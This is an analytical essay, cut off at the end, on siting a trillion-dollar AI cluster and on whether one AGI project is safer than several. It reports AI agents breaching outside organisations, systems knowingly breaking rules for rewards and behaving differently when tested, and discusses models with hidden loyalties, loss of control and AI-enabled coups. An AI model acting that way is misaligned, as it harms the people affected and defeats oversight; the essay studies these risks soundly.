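Epoch AI describes these figures as shares of generating capacity, but it calculated them from the electricity each country generated in 2024. Shares of installed capacity would be smaller. American power plants could produce about 1,300 gigawatts if they all ran at once, but they average about 500. A cluster that runs day and night can't use most of the difference, because it comes from solar and wind farms that depend on the weather and from plants that run only at peak times.

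Britain would have to nearly double its electricity supply to host the whole cluster. It would be much easier for several countries to host one 3.3-gigawatt campus each, and fibre could link the campuses for training.

Users would hardly notice where the cluster was, because network delays are much shorter than the time a model takes to generate a response. Epoch AI estimates that even a data centre on the Moon would add about two seconds of delay. Developers therefore choose sites mainly for their access to electricity. The slope of the land and its ownership matter less, though some governments want computing within their borders whatever it costs.

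### The candidates

The percentages below extend Epoch AI's comparison to other possible hosts, using approximate figures for their current electricity supply.

| Host | 30 gigawatts as a share of supply | Permission | Main security risk | US rules on advanced chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 5% | Varies by state, slow for large grid connections | Spying and theft | No export licence |
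| China | 2.5% | Fast with central backing | Seizure or copying, for any foreign partner | Licence, with limits on volume |
| Gulf states | 150% (UAE), 60% (Saudi Arabia) | Fast with royal backing | Missiles and drones | Licence, except for approved users in the UAE |
| Canada | 40% | Provinces and utilities decide | Few special risks | No licence |
| Nordic countries, together | 55–60% | Slow for new power lines | Sabotage, with Russia nearby | No licence |
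| Malaysia | About 140% | Quick so far | Smuggling of chips to China | Licence, except for American companies |
| Orbit | None | Launch and radio licences | Anti-satellite weapons | Depends on the owner and launch site |

Any host that relies on American chips is also subject to some American law. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department limited the renting of chips to Chinese customers, and those limits apply to data centres in every country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s.

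If a trillion-dollar cluster of 28 million H100-equivalents stood in Norway, Chinese companies in an international project could use less than 0.003% of it before the owner needed an American licence. The owner couldn't avoid this limit by splitting the chips between sites, because linked data centres count as one, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Chips already installed abroad can also need new American permission if their owner starts using them for such customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

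China has the strongest grid of all the candidates but can't freely buy the chips. In January 2026 the United States began reviewing licence applications for certain chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The conditions in the Federal Register cap shipments of each product to China and Macau at half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States. A giant Chinese cluster would therefore have to rely heavily on Chinese-made chips.

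Malaysia has become a harder place to build for owners based outside the United States. The November rule requires licences for chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers might pass them on to China. Companies with headquarters in the United States don't need a licence if the exporter reports the shipment, so an American developer could build in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company or an international body could. Malaysia's trade minister has also said that data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

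Canada and the Nordic countries are close American allies with cold air for cooling and plenty of hydroelectric power. They would be good places for a few campuses but could hardly host the whole cluster. In 2025, for example, Alberta's grid operator limited a first round of large new connections to 1,200 megawatts in total, about what the computers at Colossus 2 draw today.

A cluster in orbit would need no power lines. Good solar panels there yield about 300 watts per square metre, so 23 gigawatts of chips would need about 77 square kilometres of panels, around 30,000 times the area on the International Space Station. Space has no air to carry heat away, so the cluster would also need nearly 30 square kilometres of radiators at room temperature. Its owner would still be subject to national law, because under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction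 over it.

### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The best test of hosting a giant cluster abroad is under construction in the United Arab Emirates. The American and Emirati presidents launched a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, starting with a 1-gigawatt data centre, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The Emirati AI company G42 leads the project and is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother.

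To get the project, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation. In return, it gained access to Nvidia's chips.

At full capacity, the campus could use a quarter as much power as the UAE now uses, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The four-reactor Barakah nuclear plant supplies about a quarter of the UAE's electricity, according to UA.News' *从石油到人工智能*. The UAE would therefore need the equivalent of another Barakah to power the campus, and about six Barakahs to power a trillion-dollar cluster.

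Cabral (2026), in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, puts the cost of the full 5-gigawatt campus at more than $30 billion, but Reuters gives $30 billion for the first gigawatt alone. Reuters is probably right, because at Epoch AI's prices of $30–38 billion per gigawatt, the full campus would cost $150–190 billion.

By August 2026, Khazna, the company building the site, had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and was installing equipment. It expected to hand over the first capacity by the end of the year, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). Khazna's commercial chief said he had never seen a project move so fast in about 30 years in the industry, although Colossus 2 has gone up faster, without royal backing.

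War has since changed the plan for the rest of the campus. In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces threatened the Abu Dhabi project in a video that showed its location on a map. The location had not been public. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops.

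Secrecy would have been hard to keep in any case. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, and Epoch AI points out that thousands of people from many organisations work on building one.

Sources told Reuters in September that the remaining 4 gigawatts would probably go to several sites around the country. Officials were also considering missile interceptors, underground halls and, for military data, sites inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned but that it kept the details under review. G42 will still lead the project if the computing is spread across more sites.

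The war also helped the UAE get chips. The US government eased its export rules for the country in July, citing Emirati support in the fighting, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* reports that no other Middle Eastern country, including Israel and Saudi Arabia, has the same status. But Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* corrects press reports that the UAE no longer needs licences. The exemptions cover only users the US government has approved by name.

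Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* reports that eight American companies are on the list, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle. G42 has approval for only 270 days, until about 6 April 2027, and must then become a "U.S. company" or apply again. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports that Emirati officials have indicated G42 will become mostly American-owned. If it does, the UAE will host the machines but give up majority ownership of the company that leads the project.

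Political ties may have influenced the decision too. Days before Donald Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoun and others agreed to invest $500 million in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company the Trump family had recently started. Democrats call this a conflict of interest, which the White House denies.

Saudi Arabia has similar ambitions but has made less progress. Its state-backed company Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts and says it is on schedule despite the war, according to الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). In September it was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, about 1% of what 6 gigawatts would cost.

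### What a host could do

A host country has power over a cluster even without owning any of it. Its courts can freeze the owner's property or order staff to hand over data. Its police can search the buildings and arrest people, and its immigration officers can keep foreign engineers out. The grid operator can cut off the power, sometimes for ordinary reasons. A 2025 Texas law, for example, lets operators disconnect large new customers when electricity is short.

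The host could also seize the site. If the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi used chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, it would have the computing power of about 1.2 million H100s, which would put it among the largest AI data centres today. The host would also get any model weights stored there in readable form.

A host country's bargaining position usually improves once the owner has built the facility. Before construction, the owner can threaten to go elsewhere. Afterwards, it has buildings and power plants that it can't move, and the host can demand higher taxes or better terms. Economists call this the obsolescing bargain, a term from studies of foreign-owned mines and oilfields. An AI cluster is less exposed than a mine because it needs new chips every few years. A government that seized one would have a powerful machine for a while, but the United States could refuse to supply new chips.

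### Is it like storing nuclear weapons abroad?

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that putting an AGI data centre abroad would be like building and storing nuclear weapons there, while making chips abroad is more like having uranium deposits abroad. He fears that a dictatorship hosting a data centre could steal the model weights, seize the machines when the race became close, or use the threat of doing either to get its way. He would accept close democratic allies as hosts.

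The United States keeps about 100 nuclear bombs at bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, where American troops guard them. During the attempted coup in Turkey in 2016, the authorities cut outside power to the Incirlik base for about a week and arrested its Turkish commander. The base ran on generators, and the United States kept control of the bombs. This suggests that who guards a dangerous object matters more than which country it is in. But a gigawatt cluster could not run for long on backup generators, so a host country could stop it much more easily than it could take a guarded bomb.

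Theft is a better reason for his warning. Unlike a stolen bomb, copied model weights are still in place, so the owner may never discover the theft. Physical access makes copying easier, because an intruder can measure a chip's power use or radio signals to work out what it is processing. Guards and encryption reduce this danger but can't remove it while the model is running.

American policy restricts exports of AI chips more tightly than exports of model weights. The Biden administration created a control on exporting weights in January 2025, but nobody had enforced it when the November rule removed it. An American developer that wanted to run its best model in Abu Dhabi would have to satisfy the chip rules, but the removed control would no longer stop it from sending the weights.

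Aschenbrenner's argument is strong against putting a whole cluster, or the only copy of a model, under an unreliable government, but weaker against putting one campus of many there. If the UAE seized 1 gigawatt of a 23-gigawatt cluster, the owner would lose about 4% of its computing power and could exclude the site from training. Any model weights stored there would still be at risk.

So far, the damage to Gulf data centres has come from an enemy of the host countries, a danger his comparison doesn't cover. His argument also applies to the United States. For Japan or Germany, a cluster in Texas would be abroad, and a future American government could seize it or use it to pressure them.

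### Immunity by treaty

An international project could ask its host to give up some of these powers in a headquarters agreement, a treaty that typically protects an organisation's buildings from searches, its property from local courts, and its income from tax. Staff usually get immunity for what they do at work, though not for private crimes.

The United Nations has had a headquarters agreement with the United States since 1947. American officials may not enter its New York headquarters without the Secretary-General's consent. If electricity or water runs short, American authorities must give the UN the same priority as essential US government agencies. A cluster would need a much stronger promise, because it would use more electricity than most cities.

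Even a clear agreement leaves the host some leverage. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, and the UN General Assembly had to move its debate to Geneva to hear him. The owner of a 23-gigawatt cluster couldn't move it to another country in a similar dispute.

The ITER fusion project in southern France has immunities too, but its treaty requires it to obey French law on nuclear safety. In 2022 the French nuclear regulator held up assembly of the reactor, partly because of doubts about radiation shielding. An AI project might accept similar inspections, but its members would have to decide whether the host's regulator alone could order a shutdown.

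### How France got ITER

ITER shows how countries can settle a contest over a site. By the end of 2003, the European Union was proposing Cadarache in France, and Japan was proposing Rokkasho. Russia and China supported France, while the United States and South Korea supported Japan. The project was deadlocked for about a year and a half.

The EU and Japan both wanted to host the ITER fusion reactor. They settled the dispute by first agreeing what the host and the losing side would each receive, without deciding which would be which. Since either could lose, both had a reason to make the losing side's terms attractive. Japan accepted those terms in June 2005, and the reactor went to Cadarache, France.

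The EU agreed to pay half the construction cost, while Japan and the other members would pay about 10% each. Japan would get about 20% of the staff posts and a similar share of industrial contracts. The EU would also support a Japanese candidate for director-general and pay half the cost of additional fusion research facilities in Japan.

Members of an AI project could make a similar trade, with the losing country getting the headquarters, the top job or a large share of the equipment orders. But Japan mainly gave up prestige and local work when it lost ITER. A country that lost the contest for an AI cluster would also give up physical control of the machines, and extra jobs or contracts would not make up for that. It might insist on a site of its own. MacAskill's plan to split the computing between the United States and the other founders is partly an answer to this problem.

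### The neighbours

Local residents bear many of a data centre's burdens, while most of its users live elsewhere. Residents' electricity bills may rise, for example. In 2024, auditors for Virginia's legislature estimated that growing electricity demand, mainly from data centres, could add $14–37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, not counting inflation. A cluster that paid for its own power plants and lines would raise bills less, though it would still compete with utilities for turbines and gas.

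A cluster with its own gas plants would pollute the air. Thirty gigawatts of efficient plants running all year would emit roughly 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 2% of current American emissions. Nearby residents would be more concerned about nitrogen oxides and soot, some of which would come from backup generators. Plans for one site in Amazon's Project Rainier, which serves Anthropic, include 238 diesel generators. American rules mostly restrict backup generators to emergencies, because a gigawatt of them could emit enough within hours to reach the yearly threshold for a major pollution permit, according to Epoch AI.

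A trillion-dollar cluster's water use looks small nationally, but one dry valley could not easily supply it. American data centres directly used about 17.4 billion gallons in 2023. At the same rate per unit of electricity, the cluster would use about 26 billion gallons a year, less than 0.1% of what American farms use. The owner could choose chillers that blow air over the coils instead of evaporating water, though these use more electricity.

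Construction brings far more jobs than operation does. About 3,000 people were working at the Abilene site in July 2025. The Virginia auditors found that a typical data-centre building employs about 1,500 people at the peak of construction and about 50 afterwards. States nevertheless compete for these projects with tax relief. Virginia's sales-tax exemption for data centres was worth $928 million in the 2023 budget year. A county could still collect a lot of property tax on the computing equipment, unless it waived that tax too.

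These local burdens grow with the size of the site. A proposed 9-gigawatt site in Utah is in dispute. At full power, it would draw more than twice the electricity the whole state now uses, which averages about 4 gigawatts. At the national average rate for data centres, it would also use nearly 8 billion gallons of water a year in one of the driest states.

Developers have favoured Texas because it has abundant gas and fewer regulations, but a pause on approvals there has weakened that advantage. Aschenbrenner blamed slow permits and climate commitments for driving data centres to the Middle East. Local opposition could have the same effect, since residents of the UAE and Saudi Arabia have far less say over what their rulers build.

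## Would one project be safer than several?

A single project would be safer than several if it used its freedom from competitors to slow down and test its AI systems properly. It could be more dangerous if a government created it to beat a foreign rival, because it would still be racing and fewer outsiders could catch its mistakes. In simple models of races and accidents, one project is safer than several, but its advantage is much smaller if all developers share the same flaws or if a merger alarms a foreign government.

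### What one project could do better

Frontier developers have a reason to cut testing short, since a competitor may release a better model first. If the American companies merged, the new project could use its whole lead over China for testing. A merged project would also be easier to pause, because a government that wants four separate companies to stop has to persuade four boards, each of which will suspect the others of carrying on.

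A merged project could also pool safety research. Today, a company that finds a way to make its models more reliable has a commercial reason to keep the method secret, so other companies may repeat the work or go without it.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes procedures for a project run by the US government. Engineers would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a dangerous ability from a set list, and whenever effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set factor. At the time, OpenAI's own safety framework called for tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. A tenfold increase would trigger three rounds of tests at OpenAI and one at each of the others.

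Her project would have a board of technical experts with legal power to refuse a training run. Staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and a representative would argue an anonymous dissenter's case. For urgent warnings, she suggests copying CRITIC, an American intelligence system that in its first year cut the time critical news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

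Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a single project is a good idea. A regulator could require several companies to follow most of these procedures. Getting leaders to act on the warnings is harder. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question how a US national project could recognise that its own strategy was too dangerous.

### The race model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out how much safety competing teams would give up to finish first. In their model, each of n teams has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

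A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 after a disaster. The letter e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won anyway 1/n of the time, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. At equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its safety level alone, the benefit and the cost are equal:

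s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

The risk of disaster is 1 − s, or zero if the formula gives a safety level of 1 or more. Where the formula applies, doubling either the number of teams or their enmity halves the safety level.

Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results of all three formulas for a race with μ = 2.

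| Capabilities that teams know | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Four teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Four teams, e = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 19% | 36% | 33% | 60% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 39% | 42% | 61% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes risks if the second team is close behind, but doesn't need to if its lead is at least e, the enmity between teams. Public rankings of AI models could therefore add to the danger. This model of the race covers only knowledge of capability, so it isn't an argument against safety inspections. And when enmity is below 1 and skill matters little, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge.

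Extra teams can also reduce the risk. When μ is 4, e is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to four lowers the risk from 4.7% to 3.1%. Only weak teams cut corners in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against three opponents than against one.

None of this favours several teams over one. In the model, a team with no rivals would take every precaution, and its risk would be zero. But Armstrong and colleagues assume that disasters come only from neglected precautions, whereas a real project could take every precaution and still fail. The model therefore measures only the danger that racing adds, not the danger of the technology itself.

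It also shows why a foreign rival matters. Suppose four American companies and one Chinese developer know each other's capabilities, with μ = 2 and e = 0.5. The risk is 45%. If the American companies merge, two teams remain and the risk falls to 23%. If the merger also makes the two countries more hostile and raises e to 1, the risk is 42%, and nearly all the benefit has gone. (A merged project might have a larger lead, which would make it safer, but the model draws every team's capability from the same range.)

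### Four chances of disaster

More projects could mean more accidents even without a race. Scher, an AI governance researcher giving his own opinion, compares building an AGI to drawing from an urn of safe and unsafe systems, so each extra project adds another chance of drawing an unsafe one.

If four projects each have a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and their chances are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is:

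1 − (1 − 0.05)⁴ = 18.5%

A single project with the same 5% risk would be much safer than four. It would remain safer unless its risk rose above 18.5%, which is 3.7 times that of each competitor. The 5% is invented because nobody can yet measure this risk, but for any small risk, four independent projects are together nearly four times as dangerous as one.

Real developers are not independent. They use similar training methods, buy the same chips and hire each other's staff, so one flaw could affect all of them. In the next table, each project still has a 5% risk in total, but part of that risk comes from a shared flaw that would affect all four at once.

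| Risk from a shared flaw | Total risk from four projects |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.5% |
| 1% | 16.1% |
| 2.5% | 12.1% |
| 4% | 7.9% |
| 5% | 5.0% |

A single project is safer than four only if its risk is below the figure in the right-hand column. That figure is about 12% if half of each project's risk comes from a shared flaw. If all of the risk comes from a shared flaw, closing three of the four projects does not reduce the overall risk unless the remaining one becomes more careful.

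Incidents in 2026 suggest that the shared part of the risk is not small. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during tests, according to Anadolu Agency. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites that year's incident reports from OpenAI, the research group METR and the UK's AI Security Institute as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to earn rewards. Such similar accidents at two companies with separate models suggest a common weakness in how developers train and test AI. This is weak evidence, though, because two independent projects could have similar accidents if both took large risks.

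Several projects would also have more chances to find a reliable way to control superintelligence. If each of four projects had an independent 40% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed is 87%. The discovery would help the others only if its owner shared it. Scher thinks there is about a 75% chance that sharing such a solution would meaningfully change the risk of catastrophe, but he doubts that companies would give competitors something so valuable. A single project could keep some of the benefit by running several research teams with different methods, if its leaders didn't commit to one method too early.

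A project that had built safe AI might also use it to contain another project's accident. If four independent projects each had a 5% chance of an accident, the others would have to contain about 75% of accidents to make the four as safe as one such project whose accident nobody could contain. Scher doubts that defenders would do so well. He argues that if equally powerful groups tried to destroy and to protect humanity, the destroyers would win, because people die easily and can't be replaced by copies. If he is wrong, the case for several projects is much stronger. But a shared flaw would again weaken that case, since the rescuers' AI might fail at the same moment.

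### Who would notice a fault

If one project supplied all frontier AI, an error in its model would reach every user. A hospital, a bank and an air force could use different products built on the same model weights. Spreading the computers across many campuses would protect against a local power failure but not against a model error, because every campus would run the same model. With several developers, customers could at least switch to another model while the first developer looked for the fault.

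The project's own tests might miss the error. According to Rendall and colleagues, frontier AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result. A second developer with different tests might notice something the first missed, and would have a commercial reason to publicise it.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, calls competition on safety a race to the top. Companies can compete by examining each other's systems, publishing safety research to look responsible and selling safer products. Selling safer products works only if customers want safety and can recognise it. Scher replied that he had not seen a race to the top "in any way" over the previous year, and had seen little sharing of safety research that was useful in products.

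The Hugging Face attack gives both sides some support. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably been responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report. METR then published an independent investigation. Outsiders were essential, but they were the victim and a research group, not a rival AI company, so a single project could have outside investigators too.

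Secrecy would make outside scrutiny difficult. A project meant to win a military race would classify its methods and restrict who could talk about them. Academics could not repeat its experiments, and victims of an accident might not learn whose AI had caused it. The internal auditors and protected dissenters that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would replace some of this scrutiny, but the project's leaders could hide their unwelcome findings from the public more easily than those of independent researchers.

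### Thieves and spies

One project has fewer security systems to protect. Scher illustrates the advantage with invented numbers. Suppose spies have a 50% chance of stealing the model weights from a single project. If three separate companies each faced the same risk, the chance that at least one lost its weights would be 87.5%. If the spies had to divide their efforts and the chance fell to 33% for each company, the chance of at least one theft would still be 70%. To match the single project, each company would have to keep its risk below about 21%.

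These figures assume that each attempt is independent, but a trick that worked on one company might work on all three, which would reduce the difference. They also assume that spies would try no harder to steal from a single project. Hadshar and Davidson think spies would try harder and start earlier. The project would have the best model and the combined methods of every company that joined it, and China would learn from its existence how important the United States considered AGI. If the extra effort raised the spies' chance of success from 50% to 70%, the single project would have no advantage over the three companies in Scher's second case.

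The size of the project matters as well. If three companies have 100 employees each, a spy has 300 people to bribe or threaten. A single national crash programme with 1,000 employees would give the spy more targets.

A government could bring more resources to protecting model weights. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing weights without government help. But the government could give that help to several companies, or require them to meet a high standard at their own expense. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why it couldn't, though they say they are not security experts. They also think a merger would do more to stop terrorists and weaker states than to stop China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended target and would have a stronger motive to do so after a merger.

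### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for a national superintelligence project are also reasons not to start one. Supporters of such a project assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and ask what would follow.

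The advantage would be decisive only if the AI improved very quickly, since rivals' own projects could otherwise keep up. The AI would also have to be able to stop a nuclear power from retaliating. A nuclear-armed rival that expected this would see the project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres and chip factories before the AI was ready, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, and hope that the war stayed limited.

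The United States could avoid this danger in only three situations, and Katzke and Futerman reject each of them:

- China doesn't understand what superintelligence could do. In that case it isn't racing, and the United States has no reason to race either.
- China can't see how far the project has got. This is unlikely, because the project's construction, electricity use and supply chains would be visible.
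- China expects to win. The race is then so close that the United States has no spare time for safety.

Better security would not solve the problem. If China can steal the project's research, the United States loses its lead, and if China can't, it has more reason to attack. Extreme security measures would probably also concentrate the work in one place, giving an attacker a single target. Spreading the work across linked campuses would make it harder to destroy, but also harder to guard.

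If the project survived all this, its builders could still lose control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely that is, but they argue that the assumption of a decisive advantage implies that losing control would be both worse and more likely. An AI able to defeat every army would threaten its own country if it escaped control. And if its abilities grew fast enough to leave other countries behind, researchers would have little time to check whether their control methods still worked. Even an AI that stayed under control could let the few people in charge of it overpower their own country's democracy.

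Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. They illustrate this with the scores below (the United States' score comes first).

| | China holds back | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(They print the "0, 2" and "2, 0" the other way round. On the usual reading, that would make restraint the best choice whatever the other side did, which contradicts their explanation, so it is probably a slip.)

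If p is the chance that China holds back, the United States does better by holding back when 10p is greater than 2p + (1 − p), or when p is above one in nine, so inspectors would not have to be perfect. The scores are only illustrative, and the conclusion depends on a country doing worse by racing alone than by joining in restraint. In the earlier game between a leader and a rival, both sides gained by racing in secret because secret racing had only a 20% chance of disaster, and they would stop gaining if that chance rose above 35%. Someone who thinks superintelligence is fairly easy to control will therefore expect countries to be tempted to cheat, whereas Katzke and Futerman think the problem is trust.

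They give an example of how a government might reason. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build its own. If an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%, it would choose not to build.

Rendall and colleagues share the worry about racing but doubt that a preventive war is likely at present. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both the United States and China would be reluctant to attack a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly. They add that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, in which case a crash programme in the United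 States could itself start a race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium rather than a race.

*The Manhattan Trap* makes a strong case against a crash programme by one country. An attack is not certain, but the project's supporters have to believe the same things that would provoke one. The argument is much weaker against an international project that includes China, which would have less reason to attack machines it partly owned. It also does not show that several American companies would be safer. If they were racing to the same superintelligence, China would have the same motive to stop them, although it would have more targets and might be less certain of the US government's intentions.

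### One Western project or several

Hadshar and Davidson compare one Western project with several, and in practice treat "Western" as American. They expect merging the projects to reduce racing within the US, though perhaps not by much, because teams inside one project can still compete and regulation can restrain separate companies.

They find the effect on the race with China unclear. Combining American computing power could increase the American lead and leave more time to pause before superintelligence. But China might merge its own developers in response, try harder to steal the project's model weights or blockade Taiwan. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might also slow the American project. If the project were badly run, its safety work would be delayed too, so the slowdown might not provide the extra time for safety that some people would welcome. A government that had justified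 the merger as a way to beat China would also find a pause politically difficult, even with a comfortable lead.

They think nobody should be confident that merging the projects would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would do more harm than good, because it would put so much power in so few hands. They doubt that it would greatly reduce the chance of an AI takeover, since China would speed up and regulators could deal with the worst of the domestic race.

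The case for several projects could be wrong for three reasons. Good security might be possible for one project but not for several. Regulation of competing companies might fail. China might not have enough chips to speed up, in which case a merger would increase the American lead and reduce the pressure to race.

The most serious objection is that they may underrate the danger from AI itself. They put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates, and they have not modelled the trade-off. As a rough illustration, if merging cuts the risk of losing control by a fifth but adds 3 percentage points to the risk of permanent dictatorship, and both outcomes are equally bad, then merging is safer only when the risk of losing control is above 15%. At 10%, merging removes 2 points of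 risk and adds 3. At 40%, it removes 8 points and still adds only 3.

A higher estimate of the danger from AI strengthens the case for merging projects only if merging reduces that danger. If a merger made China speed up so much that the risk of losing control of AI rose by a fifth, the people who think that risk is highest would have the most reason to oppose the merger. The disagreement is therefore partly about how hard AI is to control and partly about how China would react, and neither has been tested.

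Hadshar and Davidson think how well projects are set up matters more than how many there are. They suggest, among other options, a central project that only pretrains models and tests their safety. It would have to share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would end the domestic race to train ever larger models, while many outsiders would still work closely enough with the models to find faults. But an error from pretraining would reach every product.

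They also suggest keeping companies separate but requiring them to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Scher thinks a government that stopped companies from scaling up until safety improved would already have centralised AI in many ways. But the central body could slow every company down without owning a model itself, and the companies could still examine each other's work.

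Some industry leaders have moved towards this middle course. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and for the industry to coordinate its pace, and Sam Altman agreed, according to the news agency ANI. At the time, they made firm promises about the evaluators but not about pace. Without an agreed limit on pace, each company still has the same reason to hurry.

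## Could those in control be kept from abusing it?

Outsiders could probably restrain the leaders of a single AI project while those leaders still needed engineers, officials and soldiers to carry out their orders. If AI replaced those people, none of the safeguards proposed so far would be reliable on its own, and most would work only if they were in place beforehand. Competition between developers is a more durable check, because a leader can't abolish it by changing a policy. But competing companies already give a few executives a lot of power, and the public has little say over how those executives use it.

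### The argument for worrying

Rulers need many people's cooperation, and AI could eventually do those people's work. If one project had the only frontier AI, its leaders would have abilities nobody else could match, and could use them to get further ahead. A few people might then seize a country and keep it, because nobody else would have the means to remove them.

The best-known version of this argument is *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, which Forethought published in April 2025. It describes three routes to power:

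- **Open loyalty.** A president or general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. He may not have to deceive anyone, since he might already have the legal authority to give the orders.
- **Hidden loyalty.** The head of an AI project trains models that seem to serve their users but secretly serve him. Military robots, for example, could pass their security tests and turn on the government after the army had deployed them.
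- **Exclusive access.** A few insiders keep the strongest AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, plan strategy, persuade people or break into computers until they are strong enough to take over.

A head of state is best placed to use open loyalty. An AI executive could use either of the other two routes, and both are easier if there is only one project.

### Doing without soldiers

Coups often fail because someone refuses an order. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

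A plot is much easier to hide when it involves fewer people. Suppose each participant has an independent 1% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that nobody does is about 0.004% with 1,000 participants (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) and about 90% with ten. Real soldiers watch what their comrades do, so their choices aren't independent, but the difference would still be large.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use AI internally, describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next model before its release and gradually use it to gain power for themselves. This could happen at any developer, because each has exclusive access to its newest model for a while.

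No army could replace its soldiers with AI today. To do so, it would need huge numbers of reliable robots, and people to build and repair them. Human troops would still outnumber the machines for much of the changeover, so opponents would have time to act if they recognised the danger. Anyone planning a coup would also have to trust the AI, because an AI with its own goals might take power itself.

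An automated army might not keep a dictator safe. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator who suppresses every uprising with totally loyal drones and robots, but it also notes that a cyberattack could give an enemy control of automated forces. Staying in power would therefore depend on having better computer security than any of his enemies.

### What competition prevents

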